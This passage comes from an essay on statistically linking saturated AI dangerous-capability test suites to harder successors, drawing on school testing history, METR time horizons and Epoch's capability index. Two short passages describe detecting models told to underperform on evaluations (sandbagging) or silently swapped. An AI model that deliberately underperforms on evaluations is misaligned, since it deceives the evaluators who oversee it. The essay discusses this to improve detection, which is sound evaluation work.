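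Changes to the scaffold or the token limit (the amount of text a model may process during a task) are harder to spot. If a better scaffold makes every anchor one logit easier, the anchors still fall exactly on a line, and the difficulties look the same as if the models had improved. A larger token limit mostly helps with long tasks, which tend to be the hard ones. If it lowers the new difficulties of the two hardest anchors in the example from 0.4 and 1.2 to 0.0 and 0.4, the model's new-scale ability of 2.0 converts to 5.3 instead of 4.0. Every anchor is still within 0.4 logits of the fitted line, so the change would be easy to miss.

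School tests show that small changes in presentation can matter. In Florida, the share of third graders rated proficient in reading rose from 67% in 2005 to 75% in 2006, then fell to 69% in 2007. Geisinger, Foley and colleagues (2007), in *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test Grade 3*, found that the anchor questions appeared an average of 19 places earlier in the 2006 test than when pupils had last taken them, and about five places earlier in 2007. The further forward a question moved, the more pupils tended to answer it correctly, with a correlation of 0.58. The link would have counted those extra correct answers as better reading and raised scores accordingly.

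Geisinger and colleagues considered this by far the most likely explanation, though they thought some of the rise was real. They advised against rescoring the 2006 test because no formula could correct for the moved questions. AI models usually start each task in a fresh session, so the order of tasks should affect their scores much less, but a new scaffold or token limit could still change them.

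### The 1986 reading anomaly

The best-known case of drifting anchors produced a false drop in test scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. In 1986, reading scores for the 9- and 17-year-olds had fallen so steeply since 1984 that officials delayed publishing the results. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that neither the 13-year-olds' results nor other organizations' reading tests showed a similar decline. Investigators also considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger had disturbed pupils, since it happened on a day when some were taking the test.

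Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes to the assessment but could not estimate their effect from the existing data. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that an expert panel noted that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. One of its 15 members, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued instead that changes in teaching had caused a real decline.

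To find out, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of pupils in 1988. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick led the analysis, published in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the declines probably arose because the 1986 test put the 1984 questions in a different context. Pupils did worse on the retained questions, so linking the tests through those questions made it look as if reading ability had fallen. The report still found a slight real decline between 1984 and 1986, followed by a recovery, and said the results were "not fully understood". Zwick (1992) attributed the apparent drop only in part to changes in the order and context of the questions.

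The 1990 report's advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP now keeps its questions in fixed blocks and repeats whole blocks from one assessment to the next. Mazzeo and von Davier describe its policy as assuming that any change might matter unless there is evidence that it doesn't. When NAEP makes a change that could affect the context of its questions, it runs a "bridge study" to measure the effect. An AI evaluator can do this by running the same models on the anchors under the old and new conditions. As long as the older models remain available, this is easier than testing children twice.

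The 1990 report also recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. For AI evaluators, this suggests adding harder tasks to a suite well before it saturates. The difficulty of those tasks would already be measured on the old scale by the changeover, so they would supply the hard anchors that a saturated suite lacks.

### Finding and dropping drifted anchors

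The basic check is to plot the anchors' new difficulties against their old ones and look for points far from the fitted line. But a bad anchor distorts the line and makes sound anchors look wrong. In the leaked example, the fitted line puts the leaked anchor two logits below its old difficulty and the sound anchor with an old difficulty of 2 about 1.1 logits too high.

Refitting the line with each anchor left out in turn helps identify an unsound one. Without the leaked anchor, the other four fit perfectly and the model's converted ability returns to 4.0. Leaving out any one of the sound anchors gives results between 5.9 and 8.5. Real data are noisier. If each calibration uses 20 models with even chances of success, the difference between an anchor's two difficulty estimates has a standard error of about 0.6 logits, so a shift of less than about 1.2 logits could be chance. School tests can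 reduce this error by calibrating on thousands of pupils, but AI evaluators rarely have that many frontier models.

Evaluators can also check whether an individual model solves a hard anchor while failing easier tasks, which could happen if solutions have leaked to its developer. Rivera and colleagues used a similar check to detect models they had instructed to underperform on certain kinds of question. It caught 90% of the runs with those instructions while wrongly flagging 10% of normal runs, but it worked less well when a model underperformed on everything.

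Linking a new test to several earlier ones gives another check on each link. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT program linked new versions back to four old ones, so an odd result from one link would stand out. Moses also notes that random errors accumulate as a testing program adds links to a chain. AI evaluators can rarely link to several earlier suites because current models solve almost everything in a suite from two generations back.

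An evaluator who finds that an anchor has drifted can keep the task in the successor but ignore its old difficulty when linking the suites. This makes the link less precise, especially if the anchor was one of the hardest. In the five-anchor example, suppose each new difficulty has a standard error of 0.3 units and the old ones are exact. Dropping the hardest anchor raises the standard error of the model's converted ability from about 0.4 to 0.6 logits, or from about four to seven months of progress. The remaining anchors cover a narrower range, and the model is further above them.

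Dropping anchors can also remove real progress from the link. If newer models have become much better at cryptography, the cryptography anchors will look easier than the others, and removing them would understate the models' gains across the suite. Before dropping an anchor whose difficulty appears to have shifted, the evaluator should look for a cause, such as a leaked solution or a changed grader. It should also set the rule for dropping anchors before seeing how each choice changes the forecast. With only five anchors, removing one can move the forecast date by more than a year.

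## Linking through models run on both suites

An evaluator can also link the old suite to its successor by running the same AI models, called overlap models, on both, even if the suites share no tasks. An overlap model's ability is the same each time, so the gap between its two results reflects the difference between the suites.

Psychometricians call this a single group design. Moses notes that it works with relatively small samples, since every test-taker takes both tests. With people, the main problem is that taking the first test affects their scores on the second. Kolen (1988) explains in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* that fatigue makes the second test look harder and practice makes it look easier, so half the pupils usually take the tests in the opposite order. AI models avoid both effects if each test starts in a fresh session and nobody trains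 them on the transcripts in between.

### From paired scores to a conversion

The linear method described earlier, which matches averages and standard deviations, works poorly when one suite is much harder. Suppose four overlap models score 78%, 85%, 90% and 94% on the old suite, and 6%, 10%, 15% and 22% on the successor. The averages are 87% and 13%, and both standard deviations are about 6 points, so the linear method converts a successor score to an old-suite score by adding 74 points. A later model that scores 50% on the successor would get 124% on the old suite.

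Equipercentile conversion matches scores that have the same percentile rank. It can follow a curved relationship between scores on two tests, and it never gives impossible scores. Kolen illustrates it with two 40-question mathematics tests taken by more than 3,000 people. A score of 20 on one test and about 17 on the other were both just below the 50th percentile, so the method treats them as equivalent.

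The method needs many test-takers because it estimates the whole shape of both distributions, while the linear method needs only an average and a standard deviation for each. Even with Kolen's large sample, the curve had a bump that he attributed to chance. With 12 AI models, percentile ranks move in steps of about eight points, and each step depends on a single model's score, which is partly chance. The method also has no data above the scores of the strongest model run on both suites, where later models will score.

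Smoothing the distributions helps, but not enough. Livingston (1992), in *Small-Sample Equating With Log-Linear Smoothing*, found that it cut the sample needed for a given accuracy by at least half, in a study whose smallest samples had 25 people. The heaviest smoothing removed the curve that makes equipercentile conversion worth using. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 methods on data from 1,000 real exams, using anchor questions and samples of 50 to 2,000. Other methods consistently beat unsmoothed equipercentile conversion. With 100 or fewer candidates per test, one of the two best approaches was an item response model that gives every question the same slope.

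That kind of model suits AI suites too, because it lets the evaluator convert abilities instead of percentages. In the example above, the four models' old scores place them 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75 logits above the old suite's tasks. Their new scores place them 2.75, 2.25, 1.75 and 1.25 logits below the successor's tasks. For every model the two numbers differ by 4.0, so the successor is four logits harder, and the conversion is a single shift:

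old ability = new ability + 4.0

A later model that scores 50% on the successor has an ability of 0 on the new scale and 4.0 on the old one.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard as test-takers. They split each benchmark's questions into groups, calibrated each group separately, and aligned the results using the models, which had all answered every question. Dangerous capability suites have no comparable pool of models. Most of the leaderboard's models would probably fail every task in a suite designed to challenge frontier models, and a model that fails every task can't be used to link the suites.

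### The usable window

An overlap model helps only if both of its scores are informative. Suppose that means between 5% and 95%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 95% when its ability is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 logits above the tasks' difficulty, and 5% when it is 2.94 logits below. If the old suite's tasks have difficulty 0, the suite is informative for abilities from −2.94 to 2.94. A successor that is harder by some gap is informative from gap − 2.94 to gap + 2.94. The two ranges overlap between gap − 2.94 and 2.94, so the width of the window is

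width = 5.89 − gap

The last column of this table divides the width by 1.1 logits a year, the pace in the earlier example of apprentice cyber tasks.

| Gap between suites (logits) | Usable abilities | Width (logits) | Frontier progress covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.94 to 2.94 | 3.9 | 42 months |
| 3 | 0.06 to 2.94 | 2.9 | 32 months |
| 4 | 1.06 to 2.94 | 1.9 | 21 months |
| 5 | 2.06 to 2.94 | 0.9 | 10 months |
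| 5.9 | none | 0 | none |

Suppose the successor's tasks are four logits harder than the old suite's. A model of ability 2, in the middle of the window, scores 88% on the old suite and 12% on the successor. These scores place it two logits above the old tasks and two below the new ones, and adding the two distances gives the gap of four.

With a gap of eight logits, even the best-placed model, at ability 4, scores 98% on the old suite and 2% on the successor. If each suite has 40 tasks, the model solves about 39 of the old tasks and one of the new on average, and those scores give an estimated gap of 7.3 logits. One more failure on the old suite and one more success on the new would reduce the estimate to 5.9. About three times in four, the model gets a perfect score on the old suite, a zero on the new one, or both, and then the estimate has no upper limit. The model's results show that the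 successor is much harder, but they are too imprecise to link the two scales.

The 5% and 95% limits are a convention. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which places benchmark scores on a common ability scale, also marks off scores within five points of 0% or 100%. *Person-free and Item-free measurement*, a manual page for the item response modeling program Winsteps, describes a looser rule that the psychometrician Benjamin Wright used in a 1967 demonstration. He split a test into easy and hard halves and excluded from both analyses anyone with a zero or perfect score on either half. The right limits depend on the number of tasks. At a score of 98%, the standard error of the ability estimate is 1.13 logits for a 40-task suite but would be 0.36 for a 400-task suite, so the larger suite could still contribute to a link.

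### Why the link needs older models

The newest models are often outside the window. Suppose the evaluator introduces the successor, which is four logits harder than the old suite, when the best model has an ability of 4, so it scores 98% on the old suite and 50% on the successor. Only the successor measures this model well. If the frontier advances 1.1 logits a year, the models inside the window were at the frontier between about one year and two years eight months earlier.

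The evaluator therefore has to run older models on the successor, even though they will fail most of it and their scores are of little interest on their own. Smaller recent models in the same ability range can also link the suites, and they are easier to get. Their strengths may differ from those of older frontier models with the same overall ability, so using both is safer.

A successor can also look harder than it is if it is calibrated on too few capable models. Ho and colleagues think this has happened with the newest benchmarks in their data. Moses warns that some of the most serious linking problems come from computing a conversion on one group and applying it to another. An overlap link does this by design, because it uses older or weaker models to convert the scores of stronger ones.

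### The error of a pure shift

The shift is the average, over all the overlap models, of old-scale ability minus new-scale ability. If s_old and s_new are the standard errors of one model's ability on each suite, and n is the number of overlap models, the standard error of the shift is

√((s_old² + s_new²) / n)

Suppose s_old is 0.8 logits, because the overlap models are near the old suite's ceiling, and s_new is 0.5. With four models the error is √(0.89/4) = 0.47 logits, or about five months of progress. With 12 models it is 0.27 logits, or three months. Most of this error comes from the old suite, so extra runs there reduce it more than extra runs on the successor.

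Using a shift alone assumes that one logit means the same on both scales. Winsteps' *Comparing tests or instruments* recommends plotting people's abilities on one test against their abilities on the other and checking that the slope is 1. For other slopes, Burga León's *Common-Item (or Common Person) Equating with Different Test Discriminations* gives a conversion that also multiplies by the ratio of the standard deviations, as the mean/sigma method does for anchor tasks.

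In a narrow window, however, noise distorts that ratio. If models are spread evenly across 1.9 logits, their true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.55. Measurement errors of 0.8 logits on the old suite and 0.5 on the new one raise the observed standard deviations to about 0.97 and 0.74, giving a ratio of 1.3 when the correct value is 1. A later model three logits above the overlap models on the new scale would then appear to be 3.9 logits above them on the old one, and the extra 0.9 logits equal ten months of progress. A pure shift is safer unless there are many precisely measured overlap models or other evidence that the slopes differ.

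Because the same models take both suites, the evaluator can correlate their results to check whether the suites seem to measure the same thing, but noise limits this check too. Moses cites a rule that two different tests should correlate at 0.866 or higher before anyone aligns their scales. At that level, knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. But with the window and errors just described, two suites measuring exactly the same ability would correlate at only about 0.4, so a low correlation among overlap models doesn't show that the suites measure different things. Including models outside the window usually raises the correlation, but much of the increase may only reflect how far apart strong and weak models are.

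### Models from one family

The formula assumes that the models' errors are independent, which is unlikely for models from one developer. They often share training data and methods, so if one is unusually good or bad at the kind of task the successor adds, the others probably are too. The Claude models, for example, share a weakness on GeoBench.

Suppose each developer's models share a difference between the suites that varies across developers with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. With k developers, each supplying the same number of models, the error becomes

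√((s_old² + s_new²) / n + 0.3² / k)

Twelve models from one developer then give an error of 0.41 logits, about the same as five independent models, instead of 0.27. A hundred models from that developer would still give an error of 0.31, while twelve models from three developers give 0.32. Running each task more often reduces the first term but not the second, so adding a model from a new developer helps the evaluator more than adding another version of a model it already has.

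Leaving out one developer at a time shows how much the link depends on each one's models. Li and colleagues similarly calibrated their questions without certain families of models. The calibration carried over reasonably well to the missing families and to newer models, but they had thousands of models and used general benchmarks.

### Obstacles to rerunning old models

The models an evaluator needs may no longer be available. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it, so evaluators who had not yet run it on a successor suite could no longer use it as an overlap model. When METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, it reran 14 of 33 models, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the sets of models behind its old and new trends are not identical. Open-weight models are less likely to become unavailable because evaluators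 can keep their own copies.

A provider may also silently replace a model or change how it runs while keeping its name, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes. The study compared a model's answers to selected questions with its earlier answers to them. This "fingerprint" check detected 94–97% of test runs in which the researchers had swapped the model or told it to underperform throughout. An evaluator can do the same by repeating some tasks from the old suite before running the successor.

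Scaffolds are harder to keep constant. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its usual scaffold for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. Suppose an evaluator reuses a model's old result but runs the model on the successor with a new scaffold that adds half a logit. Because the link assumes the model's ability is fixed, the improvement makes the successor's tasks look easier, and the estimated gap is 3.5 logits instead of 4.0. The converted scores of all later models then lose the half-logit that the scaffold gives them. With anchor tasks, the same scaffold would make the later models look half a logit more able. If the threshold concerns what a model can do with the best available tools, the overlap link would put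 the crossing about five months too late. The evaluator can avoid this by rerunning the overlap models on the old suite with the new scaffold, but that requires more runs.

Refusals can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose an overlap model would solve half of the successor's tasks but refuses a fifth of all the tasks, whether or not it could solve them. Its score falls to 40%, which makes the successor look 0.4 logits harder for that model. If all the overlap models do this and the developer tests later models without refusal training, the later models' converted abilities will be 0.4 logits too high. Developers can avoid this by using versions without refusal training throughout, as Anthropic did in its influence-campaign test of Mythos 5.1. Outside evaluators often have only the public version, with safeguards that block the kind of requests a dangerous capability suite contains.

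The work is also slow. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model, which typically takes at least one to two weeks. At that rate, 12 overlap models would take about 12,000 runs on the successor alone, or three to six months if METR tested them one after another. In May 2026, METR still had no time horizons for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It gives priority to models whose results will inform assessments of risk, and an old model that fails most of a new suite is unlikely to be one of them.

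Adaptive testing chooses each question according to the model's earlier answers, which can reduce the number of questions needed. Li and colleagues cut the number by up to 90%, but they still needed between 30 and 89 questions per benchmark, so the method can remove few tasks from a suite of 40 long ones.

To run unreleased models, METR has to set up access controls and work around unfamiliar software behavior. To run open-weight models, it needs a provider that runs them correctly and keeps no data, because some of its tasks are private. A developer can run its own unreleased models more easily, but a link based only on those models uses a single model family.

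### Widening the window with intermediate tasks

Adding tasks of intermediate difficulty to the successor makes more models usable for linking. Suppose the successor has 40 tasks of difficulty 4, and the evaluator adds 20 of difficulty 2. A model of ability 0 solves only about one of the hard tasks, so its ability estimate has a standard error of 1.2 logits. It also solves two or three of the intermediate tasks, which reduces the error to 0.6. A model of ability 2 solves half of the intermediate tasks, and its error falls from 0.49 to 0.33. The evaluator can use newer models that solve some tasks in both groups to estimate the difference in difficulty between the groups, which puts both groups on the same scale.

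Intermediate tasks are essential when the gap between the suites is so large that the window has closed. Adding a separate suite of difficulty 4 between suites of difficulty 0 and 8 replaces one impossible link with two, each with a window 1.9 logits wide. If each link has an independent error of 0.47 logits, the chain has an error of √2 × 0.47 = 0.67 logits, or about seven months of progress. A direct link would be better if any models could support it. School testing programs similarly lose precision when they use several reference tests instead of one. In an example from *A Note on Sample Size for Alternative Random Groups* (2022), linking several groups of test centers through different old tests takes 81,000 test-takers to reach the precision that 27,000 give with one shared old test.

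### Choosing between overlap models and anchor tasks

Testing specialists often prefer to link tests through anchors, which are items common to both. Winsteps' *Equating and linking tests* calls this the best and easiest method and suggests at least five common items, spread across the range of difficulty. That advice suits programs with many test-takers and a large supply of sound questions. With few test-takers, giving both tests to the same people can work better. Puhan, Moses and colleagues (2008), in *An Alternative Data Collection Design for Equating With Very Small Samples*, found less bias and error with this single group design than with anchors when samples had only 10 or 15 people. But their tests were nearly equivalent, so every test-taker was usable, which isn't true of a saturated suite and a much harder successor.

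Overlap models are also less vulnerable to leaks from the successor. A model trained before the successor existed can't have learned the successor's solutions, while anchors may leak long before the changeover. But if an overlap model saw solutions to the old suite during training, its old score will be too high. With four overlap models and a pure shift, a one-logit error in one model's ability moves the link by a quarter of a logit. In the earlier anchor example, a leaked task moved a later model's converted ability by nearly two logits under mean/sigma linking.

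An evaluator who can't keep any sound old tasks, or who is linking suites owned by different organizations, has to rely on models run on both suites. If the older models are no longer available, the evaluator has to use anchor tasks instead. When both methods are possible, using both is worth the extra work for a forecast that will inform decisions about safeguards, because tasks and models tend to change for different reasons. If each method has an independent error of 0.5 logits, averaging the two estimates reduces the error to 0.35. Comparing the estimates is also a weak check, since they would have to differ by about 1.4 logits before chance became an unlikely explanation.

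A bridge study like NAEP's is a more sensitive check. If the anchor results of the models run on both suites change consistently under the successor's conditions, the evaluator can look for the cause before converting any new scores.

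## Linking through human completion time or a pooled index

If the old tasks have leaked and the older models are no longer available, an evaluator can still link the two suites by placing both on a third scale. The evaluator can label every task in both suites with the time a skilled person needs to complete it, or place both suites on an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

### Reading a horizon from human times

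METR's time horizons are based on human completion times. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), software engineers work on each task with the same instructions and scoring as the AI models, typically making about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of its 228 tasks, METR lacked valid measurements and used an expert's figure instead.

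METR then fits a logistic curve to each AI model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model solves a task that takes people t minutes. At a given β, a more capable model has a higher α, and β is the number of logits the model loses each time the task doubles in length. At a success rate of 50% the left-hand side is zero, which gives

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

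For an 80% success rate, the left-hand side is 1.39 and the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). With α = 3 and β = 0.6, the model's horizon is 32 minutes at 50% and 6.5 minutes at 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6.

This is the item response formula with log human time in place of an estimated difficulty. If the tasks in an old suite take humans two minutes to one hour and those in its successor take one to 16 hours, these times put all the tasks on one scale before any AI model has attempted them. The evaluator can then compare the horizon of a new model run only on the successor with that of an older model.

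The link assumes that tasks of equal human time are equally hard for AI models in both suites. That may be wrong if the successor's tasks are less tidy, since Kwa and colleagues found that models did much worse on "messier" tasks. Suppose the successor's tasks are harder than old tasks of the same length by δ logits. The formula for the successor becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t) − δ

If older models ran only on the old suite and newer models only on the successor, the evaluator can't distinguish a higher δ from a lower α and has to assume that δ is zero. With β = 0.6, a true δ of 0.6 would then halve every newer model's estimated horizon. Moss (2026) estimates the doubling time in METR's data at about four months in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, so the newer models would look about four months less advanced than they are. Running even a few models on both suites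 would let the evaluator estimate δ.

### How closely difficulty follows human time

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by refitting METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve, the same for every model, that could rise faster at some task lengths than at others. A more elaborate version also allowed individual tasks, and groups of related tasks, to be harder or easier than expected for their length.

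Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held out a fifth of the task families and predicted how the AI models would do on them. The curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

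Recent horizons therefore change little, but a link could still be unreliable in the flat region, where a two-minute task is about as hard for AI models as a 30-minute one. A small gain in ability there can multiply a model's horizon several times over. An old suite of short exercises could fall largely inside this region.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the ability estimates from their own fit, which don't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's trend may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its figures in minutes are off.

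The near-linear relation may not continue beyond METR's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. If frontier ability rises by 1.8 logits a year and each doubling of human time adds 0.6 logits of difficulty, the horizon doubles three times a year. If each doubling beyond 30 hours adds only 0.2 logits, the same gain in ability produces nine doublings a year, and steady progress looks like a threefold acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting the tasks' estimated difficulties against their human times whenever a suite gains longer tasks, because checks on a straight-line fit would not detect such a bend.

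The relation between human time and AI success may also be weak in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found little correlation between the two on video understanding, and that another group found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of workplace tasks. Biology poses a further problem because a laboratory procedure can take days simply because cells grow slowly, which has little to do with how hard it is for an AI model to plan the work.

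### Errors in the human times

METR's analysis treats the human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler, accounts for the uncertainty in those times when estimating the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

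The doubling time is stable because it doesn't change when every task's recorded time is wrong by the same factor. If all the recorded times are twice what they should be, every model's horizon is also twice what it should be, and the growth rate is the same. The error still matters for a forecast of when models will reach a fixed horizon, such as a month of skilled work. An error of a factor of 2.3 shifts that date by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at four months per doubling.

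Human completion times in the two suites may have different errors. Suppose the old suite's times came from typical engineers, but the successor is so hard that only exceptional ones can finish it. The successor's recorded times will then be too short by comparison, and so will the horizons of models tested on it. ErnestScribbler raises a similar possibility within METR's data, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and says it could change the doubling time. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

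Averaging only successful times also leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong, many of whom would have needed longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28–47%, or about one and a half to two months of progress. People will probably fail more often on a harder successor, so ignoring failures would underestimate its completion times more than those of the old suite.

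Repeated AI runs on the same task reduce error less than independent runs would, because models tend to solve a given task every time or never. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result throughout, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Adding tasks is therefore usually more useful than repeating existing ones.

The choice of statistical method matters more as a suite saturates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. Correcting it shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models, so it also changed the trend.

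Horizons at other success rates are even less reliable, because the curve has only two parameters. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) acknowledges that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at long tasks. Suppose those gains raise the 50% horizon in the earlier example from 32 to 45 minutes and flatten the curve, reducing β from 0.6 to 0.45. The 80% horizon then falls from 6.5 to 5.3 minutes, even if the model does as well as before on short tasks. The model would appear to be further from any threshold that requires reliable success.

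Even a sound link does not determine the shape of the trend. Moss fitted four reasonable item response models to METR's data and found that they described past results about equally well but produced very different forecasts.

### Fitting many benchmarks together

A pooled index needs no human times. In the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Ho and colleagues used the equation

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

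Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so this is the item response formula applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single task. The more widely the tasks vary in difficulty, the shallower the slope.

Ho and colleagues' 1,324 scores covered only about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method works despite the gaps because each model scored on several benchmarks serves as an overlap model. Two suites with no models in common can still be linked if other benchmarks connect them. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Because the equation uses total scores, outsiders can apply it to published results, but those results often come from different scaffolds.

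Suppose an old cyber suite has a difficulty of 2.0, its successor has a difficulty of 3.0, and both have a slope of 3. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-5's capability at 2.65, so the equation predicts scores of 88% on the old suite and 26% on the successor. A forecaster can also estimate a later model's capability from its score on the successor and compare it with the capabilities of models tested only on the old suite.

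As with any item response scale, someone has to choose the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### Why new benchmarks look too hard

The bias that Ho and colleagues suspect in their newest benchmarks comes from scores near zero, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the expected score. Such scores can therefore rule out a low difficulty but are poor evidence against a very high one.

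An example with a 100-task successor shows why the errors tend upward. Suppose a model of capability 2.3 solves one task and a model of capability 2.6 solves three. The curve through those two scores gives the successor a difficulty of 3.5. If the stronger model had solved one more task by chance, the estimate would be 3.3, but one fewer would have raised it to 4.3. If both models had solved nothing, the estimate would have no upper limit.

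At the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier, an error of 0.7 units equals about 16 months of progress. A forecaster predicting when models will score 50% on the successor will give too late a date. If the forecaster instead uses the successor's difficulty to estimate the capability of newer models, those models will look too capable, and a threshold set on the index will seem closer than it is. Once later models get middling scores on the successor, forecasters can correct its estimated difficulty, but the correction may also change capability estimates they have already used.

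### The 2026 revision

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty estimates among the method's advantages. The method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts that probability at 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, the switch changed scores by only about one point on average.

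The equation is unchanged. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new method estimates how noisy each benchmark is and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that qualifies keeps its other scores. The method sets no similar minimum for benchmarks, so a new one can still enter with most of its scores near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 define the scale, so their positions on it have no uncertainty, and every other model's uncertainty range describes its position relative to them.

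The new method still can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026), Tim H objects that the choice of replacement affects the results. In the index's equation, a score of 99.9% is 6.9 logits above a benchmark's difficulty, while 99% is 4.6 logits above it. On the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, that gap is 11 index points, more than half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A model's other scores will dilute the effect, but a saturated suite can still influence the index through an arbitrary constant.

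The slope also determines how useful a benchmark is for linking. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of only 0.08. A model must gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI. WeirdML is therefore informative about a wider range of models but separates similar ones less sharply.

Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that these scores are meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores, and that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

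Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. Work on the original index also suggests caution. Ho and colleagues simulated sudden accelerations in AI progress and found that their method could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months under moderate noise. In simulations with no acceleration, however, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

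### Converting the index to a time horizon

Ho and colleagues also fitted a conversion from their original scale to METR's time horizons, in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-4's capability of 1.60 converts to 3.8 minutes, close to Nguyen and Fithian's figure of four minutes. GPT-5's 2.65 converts to about three hours. With capability growth of 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

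They fitted the conversion on about 60% of the models in METR's data and tested it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data. An R² of 0.85 means the typical error is about 39% of the standard deviation in log horizons. If that standard deviation is three doublings, the typical error is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months. Like the correlations between benchmarks, this R² partly reflects shared growth over time, so it doesn't show that the conversion can rank models released around the same time.

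The formula doesn't apply directly to current index values, which are on the new scale. A forecaster could convert them using the two models that define that scale, but one of those models is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Ho and colleagues list two versions of it, with capabilities of 1.81 and 1.97. Depending on the version, Fable 5.2's score of 174 converts to about 124 or 61 hours. Both figures are far beyond METR's 30-hour tasks, so those tasks can't be used to tell which is more accurate. The conversion can help check whether two trends roughly agree, but a link that depends on it would combine the errors of both scales.

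### Whether a general index can stand in for a specific danger

Epoch AI also calculates the index for particular fields, and the ranking of models can differ between them. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index before the latest update but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. On mathematics, Astra set a record of 170. A forecaster who judged software skill from the general index would have put Astra two points ahead when it was three behind. That five-point error equals about four months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured.

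The error could be larger for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Only one of the original 38 benchmarks, Cybench, was a cyber suite, and none tested bioweapons capability. A model could become much better at developing exploits with little effect on its general score. Ho and colleagues also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones doubles its weight, so the balance between fields depends partly on how benchmark makers divide their tasks into benchmarks.

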